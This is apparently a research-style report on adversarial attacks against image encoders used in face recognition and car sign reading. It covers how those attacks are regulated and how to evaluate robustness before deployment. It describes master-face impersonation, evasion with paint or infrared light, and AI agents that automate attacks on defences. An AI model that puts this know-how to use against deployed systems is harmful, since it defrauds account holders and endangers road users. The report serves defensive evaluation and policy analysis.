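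The small-group result also suggests that the 0.23% figure is too low. That figure represents 13 of 5,749 people, or fewer than two for each of the nine embeddings. If one embedding can match any four people, nine can match 36, or 0.63%, so the large search must have missed better solutions. Alignment and thresholds still make a very large difference, but less than the 200-fold difference that Nazari reports.

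### From embedding to face

To attack a system through its camera, an attacker needs an image that the encoder maps to the desired embedding, and some points on the embedding sphere may not correspond to anything that looks like a face.

Nazari digitally altered ordinary portraits until their embeddings approached the nine targets. With MTCNN, the altered portraits kept 88% to 97% of the original coverage, and nine portraits for CosFace matched 45.7% of people. With RetinaFace, they kept only 32% to 55%. The perturbation budget was 0.25, about eight times the standard 8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The report describes the results as plausible faces. With a smaller budget of 0.075, an altered photograph of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton matched all four Beatles under the strictest settings. Other combinations of source and targets succeeded between 25% and 100% of the time.

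The 2023 study of generalized attacks similarly used nine nearly identical pictures of Albert Einstein to match different groups of people. Their coverage was comparable to that of the best earlier work.

These are altered photographs, though, and most checks use a camera, so the attacker would have to print the photograph or show it on a screen. This is a presentation attack, which a liveness check might catch. Nguyen and colleagues found that master faces generally kept their effect in simulated presentation attacks. A living person whose unaltered face matches hundreds of others would be a much bigger problem, but these experiments provide no example of one. An online service that accepts uploaded photographs is a more realistic target.

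*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that master faces matter in practice. Many products use a commercial face recognition service whose provider is often publicly known. An attacker can buy access to the same service and prepare master faces for its encoder, which avoids the transfer problem that Terhörst and colleagues found. In tests on open-source systems and on systems built on Amazon's service, doing this cost at most $100.

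With between 5 and 30 tries, the attack succeeded 2.0 to 8.2 times as often as an ordinary impostor at an FMR of 0.0001, and 1.8 to 9.5 times as often at 0.00001. At an FMR of 0.0001, an ordinary impostor with 30 tries succeeds only about 0.3% of the time, so the attack would succeed at most about 2.4% of the time against one account. An attacker who made 30 tries on each of a million accounts, however, could open up to 24,000 of them. Limiting the tries per account wouldn't prevent this unless the service also detected the same few faces being used across many accounts.

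### Evasion as a threat and as protection

Most of this literature treats dodging as an attack by a criminal. Tong and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who wants to get past a security check. Borsukiewicz and colleagues instead consider someone at a legal protest who doesn't want a camera to record who attended. The change to the embedding is the same in both cases, so no technical test can distinguish them.

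The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the type of check matters. At a passport gate or a phone lock, the system asks whether a person is who he claims to be. Dodging only gets him sent to an officer or asked for his passcode. The danger there is impersonation, and a pattern that only hides its wearer's identity is little use for that. The views do conflict over watch lists, where a camera searches for wanted people among everyone who passes, because a method that hides a protester from the search also hides a fugitive.

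Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that misuse isn't a serious concern, since a criminal could cover his face instead, which is easier and works better. They want to make mass surveillance more expensive, not to make anyone completely anonymous. Their argument about misuse is convincing for face paint, because bright chevrons on a fugitive's cheeks would attract the attention of airport guards. It is much weaker for infrared or ultraviolet light, which leaves the face looking normal to people nearby. They also mention military uses, and the Luxembourg Army funded the research, so they had users other than protesters in mind.

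The stronger objection to face paint is that it may not protect the protesters who wear it. With the best pattern, several of the tested models still recognised more than 94% of pairs, and the wearer can't know which model the police use. Even if today's software misses a painted face, the police can search footage of the protest again in two years with a better encoder.

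## What laws and technical standards require

Most of the main laws and standards for cars and face recognition apply to the finished product and let the manufacturer decide how to test it. None of them limits how far an attack may move an embedding. The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples, but its duty to resist them covers cameras that search a crowd for wanted people, not the face scanner on an office door, and it doesn't bind carmakers directly.

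### Adversarial examples in the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems and fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The rules on robustness and security, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, require providers to make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and resilient to outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change the output. Where appropriate, providers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

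This definition is broader than the one researchers use because it doesn't require that a person would still judge the input the same way. The grid of black lines in the 2025 face recognition competition would probably meet it, although nobody optimised the grid against a model.

Article 15 specifies no perturbation budget, attack method or minimum robust accuracy, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 extends this to the robustness they tested. Providers choose which attack to test against, and Article 15 allows them to report only the results of a short attack. Huang and colleagues showed that such results can be misleading.

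Two documents could fill part of this gap. ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard, describes statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which Wang and Liu used to certify small contrastive encoders. Users choose which property to prove and the size of the perturbation. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning gives testers a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences, but it is voluntary and has no pass mark.

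Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions pre-trained components only in connection with poisoning, which covers a public encoder that somebody has tampered with. An encoder whose embeddings change too much when the input changes slightly isn't poisoned, so its weakness matters legally only if it makes the finished system vulnerable. Applying the duty to the finished system is reasonable, since a classifier head with wide margins can tolerate some change in the embeddings. But a provider that tests the finished system without trying attacks prepared on the public encoder could miss the easiest attack.

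*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of unexpected outputs from non-adversarial ones such as distribution shift. The AI Act makes a similar division, covering faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. This division now matters in practice because, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a high-risk system can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on products with digital elements, but only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration under that law covers those requirements. A declaration that covered passwords and software updates but not adversarial examples shouldn't be enough.

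### Crowd cameras and office doors

*Annex III* lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use under the Act but excludes verification, which only confirms that a person is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page defines remote identification as identifying people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The Commission's *Biometrics* page applies this definition to particular cases, some of which appear below.

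| Use of face recognition | High-risk as remote identification? |
|---|---|
| Searching stadium footage for offenders after an incident | Yes |
| Identifying a burglar from a private security camera | Yes |
| Checking visitors against a block list as they step up to a stadium gate | No |
| Letting registered visitors walk through a corridor without stopping | No |
| Unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank account | No |
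| Opening a secure door at an electricity facility | No |

The stadium gate is the most surprising entry. Like a surveillance camera, it searches a database to identify people who don't want to be found, but the European Commission considers that visitors actively participate by stepping in front of it.

This division suits the danger described in *Recital 54*, which justifies the high-risk label by the biased and discriminatory results that inaccurate remote identification can produce. It suits adversarial attacks less well. Impersonation is the main danger at a door, a phone or a bank login, but Article 15 doesn't apply there, so the maker of an office door scanner has no duty under it to test the scanner against printed glasses. In a search of a crowd, people mostly try to avoid recognition, and the provider has to take measures against this where appropriate, which gives a surveillance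 company a reason to defeat a protester's face paint.

A system can also avoid being classified as high-risk if it only does preparatory work for a human decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), software that gives a human operator general background can qualify for this exception, but software that makes a specific recommendation or evaluates the case does not. A police search that returns a list of likely matches would probably not qualify, even though an officer makes the final decision. Providers decide whether the exception applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system. Authorities can fine providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

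The draft also excludes systems that don't use biometric data, such as one that follows a person by his red scarf. An encoder could turn both the scarf and the face into embeddings, and an attacker could perturb either, but Article 15 would apply only if the system used the face.

For remote identification, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This safeguard doesn't depend on the encoder, so it should catch some impersonation attacks, especially if the attacker looks nothing like the person he matches. It doesn't help against dodging, because reviewers have nothing to check when the system misses a match. EU or national law can waive the rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

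### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including remote identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It did so mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Even after those dates, many older systems will be exempt. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no final date for systems intended for private stadiums.

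This exemption could discourage companies from fixing weaknesses in their systems. Suppose a company sells a crowd-search system in November 2027 and later replaces its encoder with one trained to resist attacks. The new encoder changes every embedding, so the company would also have to enrol everyone in the database again. A regulator could reasonably call this a significant change in design, and the company would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements. To avoid that risk, the company might keep the weaker encoder.

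### Official tests of face recognition

NIST runs the best-known public tests of face recognition. The presentation *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) describes them as independent black-box tests, open to developers worldwide and run on images that developers can't see. Its list of tests includes one-to-one and one-to-many matching, twins, morphed photographs, presentation attacks and age estimation, but no test for perturbations optimised against an encoder.

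Hidden test images prevent developers from tuning their software to the test. But because the testing is black-box, NIST sees only the software's outputs, not its gradients. A good accuracy score therefore can't rule out vulnerability to white-box attacks or to attacks prepared on a public encoder. Nazari's master faces, for example, exploit a weakness that pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal.

NIST's closest test to an embedding attack is *FATE MORPH*, which evaluates software that detects morphs. A morph blends photographs of two people so that both match the result. If a passport office accepts it, both people can travel on one passport. In effect, the forger looks for a realistic face near the midpoint between two embeddings, although forgers usually blend the pictures instead of attacking a particular encoder. A newer track tests whether software can recover the original faces. NIST updated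 the results in January 2026. These tests measure the detector, so they don't show whether a better encoder would avoid matching the morph to both people.

The main standard for presentation attacks is ISO/IEC 30107, which defines such an attack as any presentation to the sensor that aims to interfere with the biometric system. Printed adversarial glasses fit this definition even when a real person wears them. The standard requires testers to report error rates separately for each type of attack, so good results against paper photographs can't hide bad results against masks. But it doesn't require them to test adversarial glasses, and it sets no maximum error rate.

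NIST designed its own test around this standard, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans new biometrics test for presentation attack detection systems*. Ngan, Grother and Hom, in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (2023), evaluated passive software, which looks for signs of an attack without asking the user to blink or turn his head. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that the test covered 82 algorithms and that combining several of them improved detection. It concludes that the best software should catch most spoofing attempts. That may be true of the attacks in the test, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle a living person with infrared light on his face.

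According to a summary in ID Tech Wire's *Data Cards*, current US federal guidelines on digital identity require this kind of detection when agencies use face recognition at the top two of three levels of login security.

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared image straight into the software. Presentation tests don't cover this attack, which works well with digital perturbations because printing and lighting can't degrade them. The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, sets out how to test defences against injection, and ISO has been working on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456. These defences try to verify that an image came from the device's camera, so they are of little use to a service that accepts uploaded photographs. They also don't make the encoder more robust.

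### Why the AI Act mostly leaves cars alone

Before a manufacturer can sell a car model in the EU, an authority must check and approve it, a process called type approval. The AI Act leaves most of the rules for AI in cars to this system. Motor vehicles fall under Section B of the Act's Annex I. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the amended Act applies little more than the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing, and articles that mostly change other laws. Article 15 isn't among them, so it won't become binding on carmakers in August 2028.

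The European Union expects vehicle law to adopt requirements corresponding to Article 15 "in due course", but has set no date for carmakers. The same reform moved industrial machinery to Section B, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements for machinery that apply by August 2028. Meanwhile, EU countries may let carmakers test vehicles on real roads to see whether they would meet the requirements.

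UN Regulation No. 155 is the most important existing rule on attacks. It requires a carmaker to show that it has a system for managing cybersecurity risks, then to assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle. The Regulation's example threats mostly concern servers, communications, software updates and stored data. Tampering with a map on a server, as in the attacks on trajectory predictors, fits this list well, but a poster that a car misreads as a speed limit does not, because the attacker never touches the vehicle's software or communications. A careful carmaker would still include the poster attack in its risk assessment.

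The Regulation sets no pass mark for robustness. Each national authority judges manufacturers by its own methods and criteria, and the authorities share information to try to stay consistent. According to guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, an authority should upload its cybersecurity information at least 14 days before a first approval, which gives other authorities 14 days to comment.

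### The new rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of two parallel texts, a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval and a Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries with other systems. The UN Regulation isn't in force yet. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object within the six months ending in late January 2027. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

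The UN texts cover vehicles with no driver and systems that let the driver stop watching the road in at least some situations. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the texts do not cover ordinary driver assistance. So the four cars in the rooftop sign tests would not have needed approval under these rules to display a speed limit. The EU's separate rules on speed assistance require tests of whether a car reads signs correctly, but those tests use ordinary signs.

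Manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring vehicles after sale. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the texts rely more on these processes than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the technical regulation has no single performance threshold.

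The main benchmark is that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This could matter more for adversarial attacks than a clause that named them. A competent driver stops at a stop sign with stickers on it, so a vehicle that drives past falls short of the benchmark in that situation. However, a manufacturer could argue that its vehicles are safer than people overall because they don't get tired or drunk, and that attacks are too rare to change the average. Compliance therefore depends largely on whether authorities judge safety on average or in particular situations.

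Reporting after sale may reveal few attacks, because the draft guidance on the rules sets thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence. A brief slowdown caused by a false sign might fall below them.

### Industry standards and the US position

Voluntary standards help manufacturers build a safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a stereo camera system misjudges the distance to a striped fence. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so if an attacker projects the same stripes onto a van, the problem falls under ISO/SAE 21434 and a different team may handle it. The camera system fails in the same way in both cases, so a company that separates the two kinds of work too strictly could duplicate effort or leave the problem unsolved.

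ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI components in road vehicles. It is the vehicle standard most relevant to the encoder, because it covers how engineers set requirements for a model, collect its data and test it before deployment. It doesn't set a minimum level of robustness for encoders. UL 4600 lists in detail the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product should address, and it also leaves performance thresholds to the manufacturer.

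In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asks for views on the UN technical regulation and how it might relate to future US action. NHTSA also began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving on 31 July 2026, with comments open for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China has gone further and is writing national rules based on the UN text but with more detailed provisions, according to its representative at a UN working party meeting recorded by GlobalAutoRegs.

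### One encoder in two products

Suppose a research group publishes an image encoder under an open-source licence. One company freezes it and trains a small head to recognise employees at an office door in the EU. Another uses the same frozen encoder to read road signs in an automated car. An attacker who downloads the encoder can prepare perturbations for both products. The table shows who has legal duties relevant to such an attack, assuming the UN Regulation on automated driving comes into force.

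| | Door scanner | Sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the encoder | None specific to attacks | None specific to attacks |
| Company that builds the product | General product cybersecurity, including care in choosing components | Cybersecurity management, a safety case and monitoring after sale |
| Organisation that uses the product | Data protection, including security of stored face templates | Mainly national traffic and licensing rules |

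The door company's product isn't high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't apply. The Cyber Resilience Act treats biometric access readers as important products and requires manufacturers to check that outside components, including open-source ones, don't make a product insecure. The Act's main duties are due to start in December 2027. A security engineer would probably look for known software flaws in the encoder's code. It is much less clear whether the engineer must also measure how easily the encoder's embeddings move, because a patch can't fix an adversarial weakness.

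The carmaker has to prove more, but about the vehicle as a whole, so it could argue that tracking, maps and driving rules make up for a weak encoder. Wong and colleagues' simulated tests support this argument for steering attacks, but not for attacks that make the car stop.

Neither company can use the AI Act to demand help from the research group. Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs, and the Digital Omnibus made breaches subject to fines. But the article doesn't cover the door scanner, which isn't high-risk, or the car, which belongs to Section B.

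If a third company used the encoder to search crowds for wanted people, Article 25 would apply to that system. The research group would still be exempt, because the article excludes components available to anyone under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, but an image encoder probably isn't one, because the criterion in the Commission's 2025 guidelines is the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, and an encoder only produces embeddings. Since the exemption depends on the licence, a court might treat DINOv2, which has a standard open-source licence, differently from DINOv3, which Meta released under its own terms.

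Under the EU's new product liability rules, a manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by defective software in products sold after 9 December 2026, including software it took from an open-source project. People who develop open-source software outside a commercial activity are not liable. An injured passenger could therefore claim against a carmaker, which would have little chance of recovering the money from a research group that developed the software non-commercially.

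Laws and standards leave some tasks unassigned. The research group doesn't have to test its encoder against attacks before publishing it, or report how far attacks move the embeddings. Neither company has to find out who else uses the same encoder. If the door company discovers a perturbation that defeats its scanner, the Cyber Resilience Act may require it to tell whoever maintains the encoder, but nobody then has to warn the carmaker. The research group may not know that the carmaker uses the encoder, since anyone can download it anonymously.

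## What an evaluation before deployment should contain

Nobody has to test a public encoder before releasing it, so the companies that build products on it must do the testing. Their evaluation has to predict how the system will behave when attacked by someone who has studied it. Researchers have run such tests for more than a decade, and many published results greatly overestimated robustness. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field, says that poor evaluations have often held back progress even on small perturbations. Most parts of a good protocol are meant to prevent mistakes that researchers have already made.

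### Masked gradients

Most attacks follow gradients, so a system can look robust because its gradients are useless. Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the encoder receives it. Raising a value from 0.51 to 0.52 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the tester records perfect robustness. But raising a value from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, and enough of these changes can still produce a wrong answer.

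A defence can appear robust only because its gradients are useless to an attacker, a problem called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven had this problem. Its attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

Three methods of attacking defenses that interfere with the gradient are still in use. Against rounding, the attacker runs the system normally but computes the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, which works because the rounded picture is close to the original. Against a system that adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the gradient passes through so many computations that it vanishes or explodes, the attacker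 rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the long chain of computations.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random changes cause errors that the gradient attack doesn't find.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

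An attack that works properly should do at least as much harm as any weaker attack, because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. Yet Petrov and Kwiatkowska's targeted attack did slightly worse when they doubled its budget, and random noise harmed Chen and colleagues' stop-sign detector more than Auto-PGD did. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting systems, reports an attack with an unlimited budget that left a small network at 16% accuracy. The accuracy should have been zero, because the attacker could have replaced every picture entirely.

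A defense can mask gradients without showing any of the five warning signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the signs as a sufficient test.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A defence's inventors have little reason to attack it as hard as an enemy would. AutoAttack, published in 2020, reduces this problem by running four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence masks them. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models with it, robust accuracy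 fell in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a set of public leaderboards that use AutoAttack as their standard test. Its founders also invite results from adaptive attacks, so that new defences don't merely adapt to AutoAttack. The table gives averages from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) for all 186 adversarially trained models in four rankings. The last column compares each model's accuracy on clean pictures with that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design.

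| Ranking | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The top model in the first ranking has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy for the best ordinary model. The top model uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step to a network after adversarial training. This step blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average, so an attacker has fewer of them to exploit. The newest models in that ranking date from 2024.

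Bunzel complains that papers on defences almost never report the accuracy they give up. His own comparison is rough, since he had to use a merely similar design for about half the models, but the point is important for a car that mostly sees unaltered signs. Suppose an undefended network gets every attacked picture wrong. The average defence in the first ranking then gains 53.4 points on attacked pictures and loses 7.6 on the rest, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than

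$$\frac{7.6}{7.6+53.4} \approx 12\%$$

of all pictures. No road is like that. An attacker does choose the mistakes that cause the most harm, so a defence can be worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack, but the evaluation has to report both accuracies for anyone to judge.

None of these rankings covers traffic signs or faces.

### What the standard test misses

In 2024, a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" seemed to offer high robustness without adversarial training. It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, scores each class with classifiers on many internal layers, and combines the scores with a rule called CrossMax. It did well under AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced changes that looked like the target class, such as cat-like features, an effect previously seen in robust models.

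In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) then attacked the defense with knowledge of how it worked. The table shows the remaining accuracy on 100 test images from each dataset, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
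| The same, prepared on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax from the attacker's copy of the model made the biggest difference on CIFAR-10, because CrossMax was masking the gradients. None of the attack techniques was new. The cat-like changes were poor evidence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problem is mostly one of method, and that the inventors of a defence should try every known attack strategy before they call it robust.

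Attacks that maximise the usual loss, such as PGD, can also miss errors, because a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. With ten classes, suppose one perturbation leaves the right class with a probability of 15% and each of the others with about 9%. The loss is −ln 0.15 = 1.90, but the answer is still right. Another perturbation might leave the right class with 45% and one rival with 55%, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss will select the first perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives theoretical grounds for expecting common attacks to overestimate robustness in this way. Its alternative, which targets classification error directly, matched AutoAttack without repeated restarts.

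Attacks with too few steps are the easiest mistake to avoid. Huang and colleagues' 200-step tests exposed large errors, but shorter attacks don't always cause errors that large. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 and tested a quarter of the images, and its accuracies were only about half a point above RobustBench's. The difference could be measured only because full test results already existed for the same models, and a company with a new encoder would have none to compare with.

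The choice of software library can also affect how strong an attack is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result that any of them achieved across a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, ART, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A developer could therefore run a respected attack in good faith and still get a very weak test.

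Some critics have the opposite complaint, that AutoAttack is too strong. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors catch nearly all of its altered pictures. This objection assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and attackers who did know have broken many detectors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) replaced AutoAttack with FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack pushed almost every undefended model below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. That is a fair reason in a study that ranks ordinary models, but it doesn't justify a weaker attack in a company's security test, since a real attacker has no reason to use one.

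### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert work, so people have tried to automate them. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* describes a program that searches through combinations of reusable parts, such as loss functions. More recent attempts use language models that write and run code.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave such agents 51 real implementations of defences and 24 simplified versions from a teaching course. Each attack had four stages. On the real code, the best agent got 31 defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, carried out FGSM on 13 and extended this to PGD on 11. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its clean value. Old software was a big obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow.

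In the final conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching ones. The agents used models from 2025, and newer models write much better code, so attackers can probably automate more now than these figures suggest. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though the targets were language models.

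The first study's agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a company should try one on its own system. If the agent succeeds, the 
system is vulnerable, but a failure doesn't show that the system is robust, because the agent may just have got stuck on the software.

### Step 1: describe the attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that what harm an attacker can do, and how, depends on the system. An evaluation should therefore start by describing the attacker. It should state whether he wants one particular error, such as a 30 sign read as 80, or any error; whether he has the encoder, the head, both or neither; and whether he can print a sticker, shine infrared light at a camera, or upload a file.

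Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also ask how much an attacker has to hide. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match can crop the picture as long as viewers can still follow the fight. Someone on a block list who walks past guards only has to avoid looking suspicious. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

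The description of the attacker determines which of the later results matter. It can't cover an attacker nobody thought of, so it should err towards overestimating what the attacker knows and can do. If the encoder is public, the description should assume the attacker has it.

### Step 2: measure the encoder without labels

Breakaway risk, nearest-neighbour accuracy and the other label-free measures let a company compare candidate encoders before it trains a head. The test images should come from the product's own cameras, because an encoder that is robust on web photographs may not be robust on road signs. The attack should run until more steps no longer make it stronger. The evaluation should report separate results for the closest pairs of different signs or different people, although finding these pairs requires labels.

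Evaluators can use the results to rank encoders roughly and to identify the signs or faces that need the most attention later, but not to approve an encoder. In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's benchmark, the encoder with the best overlap risk was the easiest to fool.

### Step 3: attack the encoder and head together

The evaluation should attack the whole model, including any resizing or face alignment before the encoder. AutoAttack is a sensible start. The next attacks should be designed for the specific system. They should use expectation over transformation (EOT) if the system uses randomness, and they should use substitute gradients for any steps that have no gradient. Another attack should use only the public encoder, since many outsiders will have access to nothing else.

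Testers also need to test the attack. Zhang and colleagues did this by retraining the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial version within the budget. A good attack should then find one nearly every time. The attack in the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere" found one for only 60% of pictures, so this check would have exposed the attack's weakness before publication.

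Mistakes in an evaluation can also make an attack look stronger than it is. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report contained a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. They now save the altered images to disk and use a separate program to check the size of the perturbations and run the original defence on the images.

This step can prove that the model is vulnerable, but ruling out vulnerability requires a certificate, which holds only for the changes it covers.

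### Step 4: test with the real sensor

A perturbation that fools a classifier as a digital image may fail once it is printed, exposed to weather and photographed. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for designing patches that make a classifier misread traffic signs. Their version had a success rate of 75.4% in simulated views of the signs, compared with the published 77.5%. Its success rate fell to 55.0% under a different set of simulated changes in viewpoint and lighting. The patches had partly overfitted to the views used to design them.

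They then put printed patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The attack worked fairly well under different lighting, but a small change in camera angle could determine whether it succeeded. They concluded that such attacks need a lot of money and knowledge to work on real roads. This is somewhat reassuring, but the project was small and tested only one attack on one simple classifier. In the rooftop tests, two of the 30 combinations of attack and car worked every time.

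Tests of a product should use the camera that will be installed in the car or gate, across the full range of distances, angles and lighting in which it has to work. They should also include a random pattern of the same size as the attack pattern, to show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the sign or face. These tests can show that a printed attack still changes the model's output when seen through the camera, but they do not show how the car or gate then responds.

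### Step 5: test the whole system

An autonomous vehicle should be tested in a closed loop, with a simulator for collisions and a test track for real sensors. Test speeds should match those on the road, because a slower car has more chances to read and store a sign. A face recognition system should be tested with real enrolled templates, the threshold it will use in deployment, the liveness check, the limit on attempts and any human reviewer.

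Only this step measures system-level success, so it should carry the most weight in the decision. But it is expensive and can cover only a few situations. The reason for a good result can also be unclear. For example, one of Wong and colleagues' simulated cars steered safely because of GPS rules, not its vision model.

### Step 6: report the worst result over all attacks

An evaluation should report robust accuracy against all its attacks combined, because an attacker can use whichever one works on a given picture. Suppose two attacks are each tried on the same 1,000 pictures. The first succeeds on 300 and the second on 280, with 150 pictures in common. Robust accuracy is 70% against the first attack and 72% against the second, but together they succeed on 430 pictures, so the figure to report is 57%.

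*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studied attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Its new attack succeeded on 455 CIFAR-10 images where the standard combination of such attacks failed, but failed on 263 where the combination succeeded. Using only the better of the two would therefore still have overstated robustness.

In physical tests, if testers try 20 stickers a few times each and pick the most successful, luck will have influenced the choice. They should run that sticker again on fresh trials and report the second result. This result still covers only the strongest attack they found, and an untested one could be stronger.

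### Step 7: test again after every update

Changing the encoder, head, threshold, camera or alignment program can change the result. Fine-tuning removed most of the robustness of one of Nern and colleagues' hardened encoders, and even repeating the same training can produce a different result. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, produced masked gradients in some runs but not in others with identical settings. In the runs with masked gradients, measured robustness was much higher under a 10-step PGD attack than under AutoAttack.

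Testers have to optimise new attacks against each new version of the model. Old adversarial images may fail simply because they no longer match the weights, as happened when Pulfer and colleagues fully fine-tuned DINOv2. Testing only after updates would miss attacks invented between them, so a serious new attack is also a reason to test again.

### How many trials are enough

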